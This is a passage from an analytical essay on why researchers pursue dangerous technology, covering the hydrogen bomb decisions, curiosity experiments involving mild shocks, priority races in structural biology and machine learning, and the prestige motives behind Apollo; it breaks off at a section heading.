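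They are hard to reconcile with the 1949 report. The General Advisory Committee had estimated that a determined effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". Oppenheimer told the board on 13 April that "lack of feasibility is not the ground" for the recommendations, and that the members had objected because they did not like the weapon. If so, a better design should not have answered their objection, because it did not make the bomb any less likely to become a weapon of genocide.

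The members' objections in 1949 were partly technical. They wrote that their reasons stemmed "in large part from the technical nature of the super", their name for the bomb, and they were unsure whether it would be cheaper than atomic bombs for the same area of damage. The 1951 design weakened those arguments. It also made a Soviet hydrogen bomb seem more likely, because Soviet physicists could probably do anything American physicists could.

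Oppenheimer made a similar point on 13 April, in a remark that is rarely quoted. He said that if the committee had known what it later learned about the technology, it would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and should have recommended going ahead "full steam". This is an argument about a race, and it would apply equally to an ugly design that worked. If the better odds, the lower cost and the Soviet threat already explain the change of advice, the beauty of the design adds little to the explanation.

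His conduct in 1952 also fits the famous remark badly. A year after the Princeton meeting, he was serving on a State Department panel that tried to prevent the first test, rather than waiting for the bomb to work before arguing about it. The panel argued that nobody could develop the weapon without tests, and that there might still be time to agree with the Soviet Union to ban it.

Galison and Bernstein call the 1951 idea the real turning point for most of the scientists, and write that some found the new design attractive for purely technical reasons. But they don't name those scientists, and they write only that Oppenheimer "perhaps" judged the idea sweet.

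### Why Bethe joined

Bethe's motives are easier to check because he stated his conditions in advance. Teller tried to recruit him in the autumn of 1949, but Bethe refused after a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf. The two men had agreed that even if the United States won a war with hydrogen bombs, the world would no longer be one they wanted to preserve. In February 1950 Bethe told Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that developing the weapon was morally wrong and bad for national security, though he might change his mind if war broke out. The same month he said on television that the only reason to develop it was that the Soviet Union might get it first and force the United States to surrender.

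After war broke out in Korea in June 1950, Bethe began work on the hydrogen bomb that summer. He said at the 1954 hearing (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*) that he had worked on it mainly in the hope of proving it impossible. He thought conclusive proof would have given the United States the greatest security. When the 1951 idea made the weapon look possible, he felt that "we should have that first and as soon as possible".

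Bethe's hope of showing that the hydrogen bomb couldn't work was reasonable in 1950, when the calculations were going against it, and he had given his second reason in public a year before he needed it. Both facts weigh against a cynical view of his decision to stay once the bomb proved workable, although some physicists at Los Alamos had also found new reasons to carry on after Germany's defeat. The design was at its least promising on the date he gave for joining, which counts against its attraction as his motive.

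But Bethe was testifying for his friend Oppenheimer, which may have influenced his account of the breakthrough. He called it a stroke of genius that nobody could have planned, similar in kind, though not in importance, to the discovery of relativity. If that was true, Oppenheimer's opposition had not delayed the bomb. Teller, who thought the programme had been far too slow, presented the same idea as a natural development of earlier work.

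### The Soviet bomb, the spy, the war and the president

The Soviet atomic test can't by itself explain why opponents of the hydrogen bomb later joined the programme, because the test had helped to make them opponents. After it, Lawrence campaigned for the hydrogen bomb to win a race with the Soviet Union, while Oppenheimer and Conant turned against a programme they had uneasily supported because they saw a chance to avoid that race. The test mattered more to the opponents after 1951, when the hydrogen bomb looked feasible and they knew they had a capable rival.

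The discovery that Klaus Fuchs was a spy seems to have influenced politicians more than physicists. Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, had worked at Los Alamos and attended the 1946 conference on the hydrogen bomb. Truman learned of his espionage the day after announcing the programme, and the news helped push him to issue a secret order in March 1950 to prepare for production. Lewis Strauss, a commissioner who favoured the bomb, planned to show Bethe parts of Fuchs's confession, hoping it would "straighten Bethe out". But Galison and Bernstein conclude that the case did not change the positions of Bethe, Oppenheimer or Conant. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs had known anything useful about the hydrogen bomb, and said the Soviets were "marvelous indeed" if they had made progress with his information.

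The Korean War fits the dates better. Galison and Bernstein credit it with bringing in Bethe and other reluctant physicists, and it also gave recruiters their best argument. In March 1951 John Wheeler, who was setting up a hydrogen bomb group at Princeton, tried to recruit Richard Feynman. He put the chance of war by September at 40% or more and compared the explosive power of atomic bombs with the output of wartime factories. Wheeler had also appealed to scientific interest, telling the head of Princeton's physics department that no other war project would give graduate students such a range of ideas. But he relied mainly on the emergency with Feynman, who still declined.

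Before Truman's order in January 1950, an eminent physicist who opposed the bomb might have helped to stop it, but afterwards he could do little more than refuse to work on it himself. In Polenberg's edition of the hearing, Fermi says he had thought that one should try to outlaw the weapon before it was born. After the order, that was much less likely, and Fermi went to work on the calculations. Oppenheimer testified that his committee never again raised the moral issues or questioned the basic decision.

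The order did not force anyone to work on the bomb, though. In March 1950 Bradbury complained that he couldn't recruit enough theorists, partly because men like Oppenheimer and Bethe showed no enthusiasm. Opposing the bomb could also hurt a scientist's standing. Conant lost an election for president of the National Academy of Sciences that spring, and the chemist Wendell Latimer, who supported the bomb, later told the FBI that he had helped to defeat him.

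Fermi and Bethe joined the work in 1950, after the president had decided to go ahead with the bomb but while the design was still poor, so the appeal of a good design can't be why they joined.

### Sakharov and the Soviet side

Andrei Sakharov was one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later his country's best-known dissident. In his *Memoirs* (1990), he describes joining a research group on the weapon in 1948, a year and a half before Truman's order. He writes that nobody asked whether he wanted to, but that the energy and absorption he brought to the work were his own. He believed that the Soviet Union needed the bomb to balance American power, and he also describes the physics of nuclear explosions as a paradise for a theorist. Because he both believed in the bomb's purpose and loved the physics, his case cannot show whether either motive would have been enough alone.

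Sakharov also thought that Stalin's government would have seen any American renunciation as a trick or a sign of weakness and kept working on the bomb. If he was right, the majority's plan to lead by example would have failed. But he would not have made the Soviet decision, and Washington never made the offer. His objection is also weaker against the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, which was meant to rely on detecting tests rather than on trust.

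Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later argued that the United States may have missed a chance to prevent the race. The Soviet Union did not test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, twenty months after the first American test of one that a plane could carry. This suggests that the United States could have safely waited for a Soviet answer, but not that the Soviet Union would have agreed.

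### Finding out meant building

Many people wanted to know whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, including some who hoped it was not. In October 1945 Bradbury told his staff that studying it was like studying cancer, which nobody wants to catch. He added that another test, if it was not directly for a weapon, "might even be FUN". In 1948 Fermi told the advisory committee that it was unwise to remain ignorant of the possibilities. Ulam believed that people should not start projects that might end horribly, but that once such a possibility existed, it was better to find out whether it was real.

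Physicists can usually satisfy this kind of curiosity without making a weapon, but here they could not. The General Advisory Committee noted in 1949 that no experiment short of an actual test would do much to show whether a design worked. Bradbury had made the same point in 1945: "only by building something do you actually finally determine feasibility". Scientists who wanted the bomb, were merely curious about it or hoped to prove it impossible could therefore all end up doing the same calculations.

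Teller is the most likely example of a scientist whose attraction to the hydrogen bomb did not depend on circumstances. He spent nearly all of the last year of the war working on it while most of his colleagues worked on the atomic bomb, although Oppenheimer thought in May 1945 that the hydrogen bomb would take at least three more years. That October, Teller argued that nobody could prevent the weapon and that knowing its full dangers would help international control. By 1950, his main argument had become that the United States had to build the weapon before Stalin did.

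Teller deeply distrusted the Soviet Union, so fear may also have motivated him. But he persisted through 1950, when, in Bethe's opinion, the calculations would have led nearly any other scientist to give up. Without that persistence, the "sweet" design of 1951 might not have existed.

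## Will people accept harm to satisfy curiosity?

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had so many reasons to keep working that their letters and memoirs cannot show whether curiosity alone would have been enough. Psychological experiments can get closer to an answer. In several of them, many participants risked something unpleasant, often a mild electric shock, to learn a fact that was of no use to them. However, none of the participants had to decide whether someone else should get the shock.

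### An itch for one missing fact

In *The psychology of curiosity*, the behavioural economist George Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as a "cognitively induced deprivation", an unpleasant sense of missing particular knowledge. It arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. He wanted to explain why curiosity is intense, impulsive and short-lived, and why learning the answer so often disappoints.

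In this information-gap theory, people who know nothing about a subject feel little curiosity about it because they don't know what they are missing. As they learn more, they focus more on what they still don't know. For example, someone who can name 47 of the 50 American states thinks about the three they can't name, while someone who can name only five isn't bothered by the rest.

The theory also predicts that people will be more curious when one more piece of information might make sense of everything. In *The Psychology of Curiosity*, a reader's summary of the paper, Boris Smus describes a test in which people uncovered squares in a grid. They uncovered more squares when the grid hid a single large animal than when each square hid a different animal.

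Golman and Loewenstein (2014) present a later mathematical version in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*. They divide the desire for information into three parts: its usefulness for later decisions, curiosity, and how much someone likes thinking about the subject. They assume that uncertainty is unpleasant in itself, so people may want an answer even if it won't affect what they do. But people may avoid an answer, such as a medical test result, because they don't want to think about the subject.

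### What the theory predicts about researchers near a result

The theory implies that curiosity is strongest in the specialists who could build the technology, because they can see exactly what is missing. These specialists are often also best able to see the danger. Rivals should make the curiosity stronger. Golman and Loewenstein suggest that a question occupies people more when the answer is knowable, and more still when others around them already know it. A researcher who hears that a competitor has succeeded may therefore become both more curious and more worried, and an observer would find it hard to tell which feeling made them speed up.

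Curiosity should also be strongest when the answer seems close, but "close" can mean two things. A researcher may be almost sure what the answer is, or may be one experiment away from finding out. Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, asked 19 students at the California Institute of Technology to guess the answers to 40 trivia questions and rate both their confidence and their curiosity. The results fitted this curve, where P is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1:

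curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

Curiosity peaks when people are about 46% confident that they know the answer. By 90% confidence it is low, almost the same as for people who have no idea.

Being close to an answer doesn't seem to make people much more curious either. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports three experiments in which the effort needed to get an answer made almost no difference to how curious people were. The one exception was that people who were already confident felt more curious when the answer took 15 key presses instead of 60.

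Curiosity should therefore be strongest when researchers have a precise question, a way to answer it and little idea what the answer will be. The plutonium bomb before the Trinity test fits this description well, but the hydrogen bomb design of 1951 less so. Curiosity about whether a hydrogen bomb was possible should have been greater in 1949, when the government's advisers gave it a better than even chance, than after the new design had made success likely. Oppenheimer may have found that design "sweet" because he admired an elegant solution or wanted to see it work, but probably not because of a gap in his knowledge.

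Curiosity does not always peak at middling confidence. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, Frede, Bardach and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work in which the peak depended on what people expected to need. When unfamiliar questions were as likely to come up again as familiar ones, people were most curious about what they knew least.

Frede and colleagues also tested whether pointing out a gap in people's knowledge is enough to make them curious. In two experiments with 501 and 511 people, participants took a quiz on elephant conservation in Botswana and then chose which chapters of an article to read. Some first saw a score showing how much they already knew about each chapter. Those who learned they knew a third or two thirds of the material were more likely to read the chapter than people who saw no score. This supports Loewenstein's claim that people have to notice a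 gap before it bothers them, though participants gave up only a few minutes to read.

### The shock pens

In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan tested whether people would do something unpleasant just to end their uncertainty. They left 54 students in a room with ten trick pens, supposedly left over from an earlier experiment, and told the students they could click the pens to pass the time. For half of the students, red stickers marked five pens that would give a shock and green stickers marked five that would not. The other half saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some would give a shock. The shock was about 60 volts, according to Pacific Standard's *Aren't You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?*.

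Students with yellow pens clicked about five of them, while those who knew what each pen would do clicked about three. People may have wanted to try one pen of each kind, which takes more clicks when the pens all look the same. Hsee and Ruan therefore ran a second study in which everyone saw ten pens of each colour. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* reports that participants clicked 42% of the yellow pens and 14% of the red and green ones.

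The first study is weaker evidence of accepting harm than it may sound. Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* reports that students who knew what each pen did clicked about two red pens and one green on average. They chose a guaranteed shock more often than a pen that did nothing, so the shock can't have put them off much. If half of the yellow pens were live, five clicks would have brought two or three shocks, hardly more than the other group got, so uncertainty would have increased the number of clicks much more than the number of shocks.

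Boredom is also hard to rule out as an explanation. Scientific American argues that it would affect both groups equally, but a pen with an unknown effect is more entertaining than one with a labelled effect.

In the third study, 53 students were shown a screen with 48 buttons. Some buttons played fingernails on a chalkboard, some played running water, and those with a question mark could play either. Students each pressed about 39 buttons on average when 44 had question marks, and about 28 when only four did. Those who pressed more buttons reported feeling worse afterwards, and the students with mostly uncertain buttons were less happy than the others, so satisfying their curiosity did not make up for the unpleasant sounds, at least in the short run.

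In the last study, people online could click on obscured pictures to reveal cockroaches, centipedes and other bugs. Uncertainty again led to more clicking and worse moods. But participants clicked on fewer pictures and felt happier when Hsee and Ruan first asked them to predict how they would feel about their choice. Apparently they could foresee the unpleasantness but had not thought about it until asked.

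This is the most practical finding in the paper, because the question takes almost no effort to ask. It makes people consider the consequences before they act, whereas Rotblat said his curious colleagues wanted to see the test before they debated the bomb. However, the question reduced the clicking without stopping it, and the effects of a new weapon are much harder to predict than your own disgust at a cockroach.

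In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016), Hsee asks whether people who study how to alter the human genome or build new weapons of mass destruction may be satisfying their curiosity without enough attention to the risks. His experiments make that a reasonable question, but they can't answer it because they tested students passing the time in a waiting room.

### Gambling on a shock to learn a magic trick

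Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, tested whether people would risk electric shocks to satisfy their curiosity or hunger. In their first experiment, 32 volunteers who had gone without food for at least two hours watched videos of magic tricks and looked at pictures of snacks. After each one, they rated how much they wanted to know the secret or eat the food. A wheel of fortune then showed them the odds of a gamble, which they could accept or decline. The chance of losing ranged from one in six to five in six. Winning improved their chances of getting the secret or the snack after the session, and losing increased the amount of electric shock they could expect.

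People gambled less often as the risk of a shock rose, but at any given risk, more curious people gambled more often. Hunger had a similar effect. Knowing the secret of a card trick was no use to them, so this is fairly direct evidence that people will risk discomfort for knowledge alone. Boredom is a weaker explanation here than in the pen study, because people learned the secrets only after the session and still had something to do if they turned down a gamble.

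To check whether curious people had convinced themselves that they would win, Lau and colleagues asked another 29 volunteers to estimate their chances before each decision. Curiosity again made people more willing to gamble but had no detectable effect on their estimates, so they seem to have understood the risk and accepted it.

Another 61 volunteers did the task in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks. The striatum, a brain region involved in processing rewards, was more active when they accepted a gamble, whether for food or for an answer. Lau and colleagues think this fits an attraction to knowledge, like the attraction to food, better than an escape from an unpleasant state. But they did not ask volunteers how their curiosity felt, so they could not rule out Loewenstein's account. Noordewier and van Dijk (2020), in *Deprivation and discovery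 motives determine how it feels to be curious*, allow that curiosity can involve both attraction and discomfort.

The volunteers risked very little. The researchers set the shock at a level each person found uncomfortable but not painful, and they never gave any shocks. But most participants in the later experiments said they had expected one.

No other group appears to have repeated the pen experiments exactly, and a related study gives them only partial support. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, participants who were supposed to entertain themselves with their thoughts could also give themselves shocks. They showed no clear preference for the shock of random strength, although the Pandora effect would predict one. Most tried every type. But many said afterwards that they had been curious, and fewer people shocked themselves when they had been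 able to sample the shocks beforehand, as one would expect if curiosity fades once people know what the shocks feel like.

### When somebody else gets the shock

All of these experiments used small harms, and ethics committees would not allow large ones. Lau's volunteers became more cautious as the odds got worse, so they were weighing their curiosity against their fear.

A simple calculation shows why it matters who bears the harm. Suppose the secret of a trick is worth *c* to a gambler, a shock is as bad as *h*, and the chance of losing is *p*. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *ph*. On the most dangerous wheel, where *p* is five in six, the secret has to be worth more than five times as much as the shock is bad. On the safest wheel, it has to be worth only more than a fifth as much.

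If a stranger gets the shock instead, we have to multiply *h* by how much the gambler cares about the stranger. A gambler who doesn't care at all should accept every time, even for a dull trick. One who would rather suffer than hurt someone else should accept less often than if the shock were their own. The experiments measured how people trade their own discomfort for an answer, so they don't show how much weight people would give to a stranger's discomfort.

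Dangerous technology mostly harms people other than those who build it, often years later. Someone who clicks a shock pen feels the shock at once and can stop if they dislike it, but a physicist may never meet anyone a weapon injures and will have finished the work by the time it injures them.

The time that research takes could make people either less or more willing to accept harm out of curiosity. Clicking a pen takes a second, but people on a weapons project have years to reconsider. If curiosity is as short-lived as Loewenstein says, one unanswered question should not keep anyone working that long. But in research each answer tends to expose another gap in knowledge, so curiosity can keep returning.

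The same theory also explains how someone could be very curious about whether a device will work but incurious about its victims. In Golman and Loewenstein's model, people avoid the kind of subject that includes what the device would do to a city. This would fit the witnesses from Los Alamos who remembered not thinking about the bomb's effects, although they were also extremely busy, which may be another reason.

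None of the experiments described here let a participant's curiosity harm anyone else. *The Impact of Epistemic Curiosity on Traffic Risky Behavior* comes closer, since people who take risks on the road can injure others, but they also endanger themselves. A direct test would not be hard to design. One student could click the pens while another, in the next room, got the shocks.

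## How does credit for being first turn research into a race?

Scientists get credit for being first to a discovery, which gives them a reason to hurry. They have fought over who was first at least since Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz quarrelled about calculus, and they are seldom pleased when a rival finds an answer before they do, which they call getting "scooped". The desire for credit explains this better than curiosity does, since a researcher who only wanted to know the answer would be glad that a rival had saved them the trouble of finding it.

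### Why only the first discovery counts

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard account in 1957, in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. He argued that disputes over who was first arise because scientists are expected to do original work but keep almost no ownership of it. Once a result is published, anybody may use it, and the discoverer still owns only "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in producing it. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein quote this passage in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). Merton did not think that scientists were unusually vain, since modest people got into these disputes too, and so did friends with nothing to gain.

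Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, gave an economic version of this account that helps explain why the runner-up gets so little for doing the same work. Once the first paper is out, a second team can't prove that it would have succeeded without reading that paper, so even readers who want to share the credit can't tell who deserves it. Society also gains nothing from a second discovery of the same thing, a point that Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) make in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* with the example of the wheel.

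When credit goes to whoever finishes first, researchers benefit from anything that helps them finish sooner. They can work longer hours or skip a check, so effort and haste tend to rise together. Competing this way is also risky for researchers, though a fixed salary offsets some of the risk, according to AcaWiki's summary of the 1994 paper *Toward a new economics of science*.

The philosopher Michael Strevens defends the priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a way to divide resources among research programmes so that society gets the most benefit. Someone who would probably finish third in a crowded field has a good reason to try something else. But researchers can only avoid a crowded field if they know it is crowded, and in secretive fields they often don't.

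### What second place costs

Beaten teams often drop their projects and leave no record, which makes the effect of losing hard to measure. Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where losing teams do leave a record. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the deposit secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, it releases the structure after a year.

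Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two or more teams deposited the same or a very similar protein before any of them released it. The losing team had therefore finished its work without seeing the winner's. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

In one of them, a team in Irvine, California, deposited the structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a team in Leiden deposited a nearly identical one a week later. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science*, among the most prestigious journals, and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a more specialised journal and received 39.

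This was close to the average result. Losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning ones and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. Much of the citation gap came from losing papers being published in lesser journals. Between two papers in the same journal, the gap was about 4%. Editors therefore seem to care more than readers do about who was first.

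The delay between papers and the laboratories' reputations also affected citations. Papers that came out within a month of each other did equally well, but one that came out eight months later received about half as many citations. A well-known laboratory received 65% of the combined citations when it beat an obscure one, and it still received more than half when the obscure laboratory was first, with 54% to its rival's 46%.

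Scientists expect to be beaten to publication much more often, and to lose many more citations when they are, than the archive shows. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project. On average, they put the chance of a rival publishing first at 27%, compared with about 3% in the archive. If the rival's paper received 100 citations, they expected 41 for their own, a penalty of 59%. The question described an outstanding project overtaken early, so the most similar races in the archive are a somewhat fairer comparison than all races. In those, the chance of losing was about 8% and the penalty was about 14%.

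Some of this pessimism may be a misunderstanding. Hill and Stein suggest that the biologists may have been thinking of rival papers that overlap with their own work in ways the archive doesn't count. People also hear more about bitter disputes than about teams that quietly share the credit.

The biologists may still know of losses that citations don't measure, since prizes and professorships are harder to share than citations. Losing also seems to affect researchers' later careers, because members of beaten teams received about 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices 34% fewer. The 21% figure covers only close finishes. Teams that a rival overtook before they had deposited anything faced a gap of 28%, and the data omit those that gave up at that stage. The true penalty for losing is therefore probably higher than 21%, though far from total. However, researchers' haste depends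 more on how large they believe the penalty is than on its actual size, because they choose how fast to work before they know who has won.

### The best problems get the hastiest work

Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether competition makes research worse in a companion study, *Race to the Bottom*. They predicted how many citations each of 20,434 protein structures would attract, using only facts scientists could have known beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. The prediction was rough, but it let them compare promising proteins (at the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (at the 10th).

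The promising proteins were about 60% more likely to end up in a race. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, measured by how precise they were and how well they fit the experimental data. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper.

To check whether important proteins were simply harder to solve, Hill and Stein adjusted for size and complexity, which made little difference. They then looked at scientists with less reason to race, in structural genomics groups that the US government funds to solve a wide variety of proteins. Only about a fifth of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal. The groups spent more time on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, whereas other scientists spent less. On unpromising proteins, their work was about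 as good as other scientists'. Using the groups as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition cut more than four months from work on promising proteins and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

Other teams later repaired about three-quarters of the damage by solving the same proteins again. But a better structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment, at roughly $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Their estimate leaves out the benefits of speed, which gives other researchers a usable structure sooner.

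In a survey experiment, they also asked 309 structural biologists how they would finish a project, telling some that a rival was very unlikely and others that one was almost certain. The first group planned to take 17 months and the second 11. Yet the second group planned only about 3% fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments. Perhaps they would save the time elsewhere, or perhaps few scientists like to admit they would skip a check. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers in ten fields, a likely rival shortened planned work in every field and reduced planned checks in most.

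### When haste pays

An example simplified from Hill and Stein's model shows how the division of credit affects whether a team works carefully or quickly. Two teams are working on the same problem. A careful paper is worth 100 points of credit and a quick one 70. A quick team always finishes before a careful one, and teams working at the same pace are equally likely to finish first. Each team receives its paper's value multiplied by the share of credit for its place, first or second.

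The table shows one team's expected reward under three ways of dividing credit: winner takes all, the 56–44 split that Hill and Stein measured, and the 71–29 split that their biologists expected.

| Share for first and second | Careful, against a careful rival | Quick, against a careful rival | Careful, against a quick rival | Quick, against a quick rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | 50 | 70 | 0 | 35 |
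| 56–44 | 50 | 39 | 44 | 35 |
| 71–29 | 50 | 49.7 | 29 | 35 |

If the winner takes everything, each team does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both therefore hurry and get 35, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful. Under the 56–44 split, each team does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Under the 71–29 split, a team should be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful and should hurry if it doesn't. Two teams that overestimate how much they would lose by finishing second could therefore start a race that the real rewards would not justify.

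More generally, let *f* be the winner's share and *q* the value of quick work as a fraction of the value of careful work. Rushing scores higher than working carefully if *fq* > ½ against a careful rival, or if *q*/2 > 1 − *f* against a quick one. The result depends heavily on the 70 points for quick work, which is an invented figure. At 90 points, rushing scores higher even under the 56–44 split.

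This matters for dangerous technology because the person who skips a step doesn't always suffer the consequences. A blurry protein structure weakens a paper, so researchers lose something by rushing. But skipping a safety test that would have protected strangers may not make the result less impressive. In that case *q* is close to 1, and a slight advantage for the winner is enough to make rushing worthwhile. Theorists have modelled AI races along these lines, with competitors cutting safety.

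### What scientists will give up for freedom

Salaries can also indicate what researchers want. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern surveyed postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers and compared the offers each person had received. Comparing pay between people would have been misleading, because the strongest candidates may get both more money and more freedom. His results suggest that the biologists accepted about 20% less pay for more scientific freedom, such as permission to publish or to continue their own projects.

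*Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, a later study by Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach, looked at how doctoral students weighed publishing against pay in industry jobs and found that some would not accept lower pay in order to publish. An employer that wants secret research can therefore look for people who don't mind secrecy, without paying all of them extra.

The 20% of salary that scientists give up in Stern's study can't be attributed to curiosity alone. Continuing their own projects satisfies their curiosity, but publishing brings them recognition and makes them easier to hire, so they may earn back some of the lost salary later. The physicists at Los Alamos could publish almost nothing about the bomb while they were building it, so any credit had to come from colleagues who knew about the project or wait until after the war.

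How much researchers hurry is better evidence than their salaries of whether curiosity or the wish for credit drives them. In Hill and Stein's survey experiment, the project was equally interesting in both versions, and only the chance of a rival changed. Curiosity might make someone impatient for an answer, but it would do so equally without a rival. The six months that the biologists cut from their schedules therefore look like the effect of competition for credit.

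Scientists' choice of problem is harder to interpret. Because more researchers pursue promising proteins, Hill and Stein conclude that they choose projects with citations in mind, not just out of interest. But a protein that will attract many citations often matters for a disease, so a scientist who wanted to help patients would choose it too. A scientist can also have several motives at once. Charles Darwin wrote that his love of natural science had been "much aided by the ambition to be esteemed by my fellow naturalists". He also complained that naming a species after whoever first described it put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

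### Races in machine learning

Computer science was not among the ten fields in the survey. Hill and Stein would expect the same pattern wherever researchers agree on which problems are promising, losing the race carries a real penalty, and having less time leads to worse work. Machine learning researchers can agree easily because they have benchmarks, standard tests with public rankings that show who is ahead. The effect on quality is harder to establish because the field has nothing like the protein archive's secret deposits and independent scores.

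A dispute over the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, closely resembled a traditional priority race. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, after former medallists had graded the answers. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later, with marks from the contest's own coordinators. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company had waited because the organisers wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to be celebrated first. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had been asked only to wait for the closing ceremony, and had done so.

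Both models had already solved the problems, so the hurry affected only the announcement. A two-day gap between protein papers would have made no difference to citations, but it evidently mattered to the companies, since they argued about it in public.

Leaderboards tempt companies to work on their rankings as well as their models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that the site let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the highest score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so the actual distortion was probably smaller, and the site's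 operators disputed parts of the study. Still, the private testing was work that could raise Meta's ranking without improving its model.

Conference deadlines can also produce hasty papers, but teams hurry to meet them even when they have no rivals, so late nights before a submission date are poor evidence of a race. Machine-learning researchers commonly post their papers online before a conference accepts them. Hill and Stein mention this practice as a way to ease competition, since a team can claim priority early and then finish the work properly. But it could also just lead teams to race to post a rougher draft.

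### How companies differ

Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, distinguish scientists, who add to public knowledge, from technologists, who want private returns from it. Barba Navaretti and colleagues attribute the difference to institutions rather than subject or methods, so a researcher can switch between the two by doing the same work for a different employer. Academic science has to reward disclosure, because nobody can credit a result they haven't seen. A company can keep a discovery secret, let someone else publish it first and still make money from it.

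Customers also don't care whether the second company could have succeeded without studying the first one's product. If the later product is better or cheaper, it can take most of the market, whereas a better second paper rarely takes most of the credit. A company can therefore have less reason to hurry than a university laboratory, but it can have more if early customers tend to stay or if investors see a lead as proof of talent.

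Frontier AI companies keep many of their training methods secret, as technologists would, but they publish benchmark scores and compete openly to be first, as scientists do. Many of their researchers trained in universities, where being first to a discovery made careers, and they may want to announce a result even when their employer would earn more by waiting.

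## When do governments pay for a technology to gain prestige?

Governments also compete to be first, and they can spend far more than a laboratory. The American Moon programme is the best-documented case, because its planners wrote that they wanted prestige and the president said much the same on tape. Nuclear weapons and AI also have military or commercial uses, so it is harder to tell how much of the spending is for prestige.

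### Choosing a race the United States could win

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. John F. Kennedy, president for less than three months, had shown little interest in sending people into space. When he considered a Moon landing that April, the estimated cost of more than $20 billion put him off, according to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. About a week later he took the idea up again at the same estimated cost, as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba brought the United States its second humiliation that month.

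In *Memorandum for Vice President*, dated 20 April, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson whether the country could beat the Soviet Union with a space laboratory, a trip around the Moon or a landing there. He also asked whether any other space programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win". His remaining questions were about cost, working hours, rockets and effort, and he did not ask what anyone would do on the Moon.

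Johnson (1961) replied eight days later, in *Evaluation of Space Program*, that other countries would tend to side with whichever power they expected to lead the world, and that they increasingly judged this by achievements in space. If he was right, the landing had a purpose, since impressing other governments would help keep them out of the Soviet camp. But he gave no example of a country that had changed sides because of a Soviet launch.

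The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun explained to Johnson that the United States had a better chance of winning if it chose a harder goal, such as landing on the Moon. The Soviet Union had more powerful rockets and could probably win any contest that used them. But a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet one, and neither country had that.

James Webb, the head of NASA, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, sent Johnson a joint report on 8 May. They gave four possible reasons for a space project: science, commercial or civilian use, military use and prestige. They did not think the United States was behind in the first three, but they called for a "positive decision" to pursue projects for prestige and accepted that the other benefits might be "marginal or economically unjustified" by ordinary standards. They wanted to add $626 million to the next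 year's budget, including $385 million for the spacecraft and rockets for a landing and $72 million for communications and weather satellites, which had obvious uses.

Kennedy's scientific advisers had also put prestige first among five motives for a space programme, in the Wiesner Committee's *Report to the President-Elect of the Ad Hoc Committee on Space* (1961). They thought that uncrewed spacecraft would have to do the exploring for the time being, but they were sure that people would be "compelled" to go into space as soon as they could, as they had been to climb the highest mountains. This is the technological imperative, but the Moon is a poor example of it, because nobody landed there for more than half a century after December 1972, although Apollo had shown that it was possible.

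### "I'm not that interested in space"

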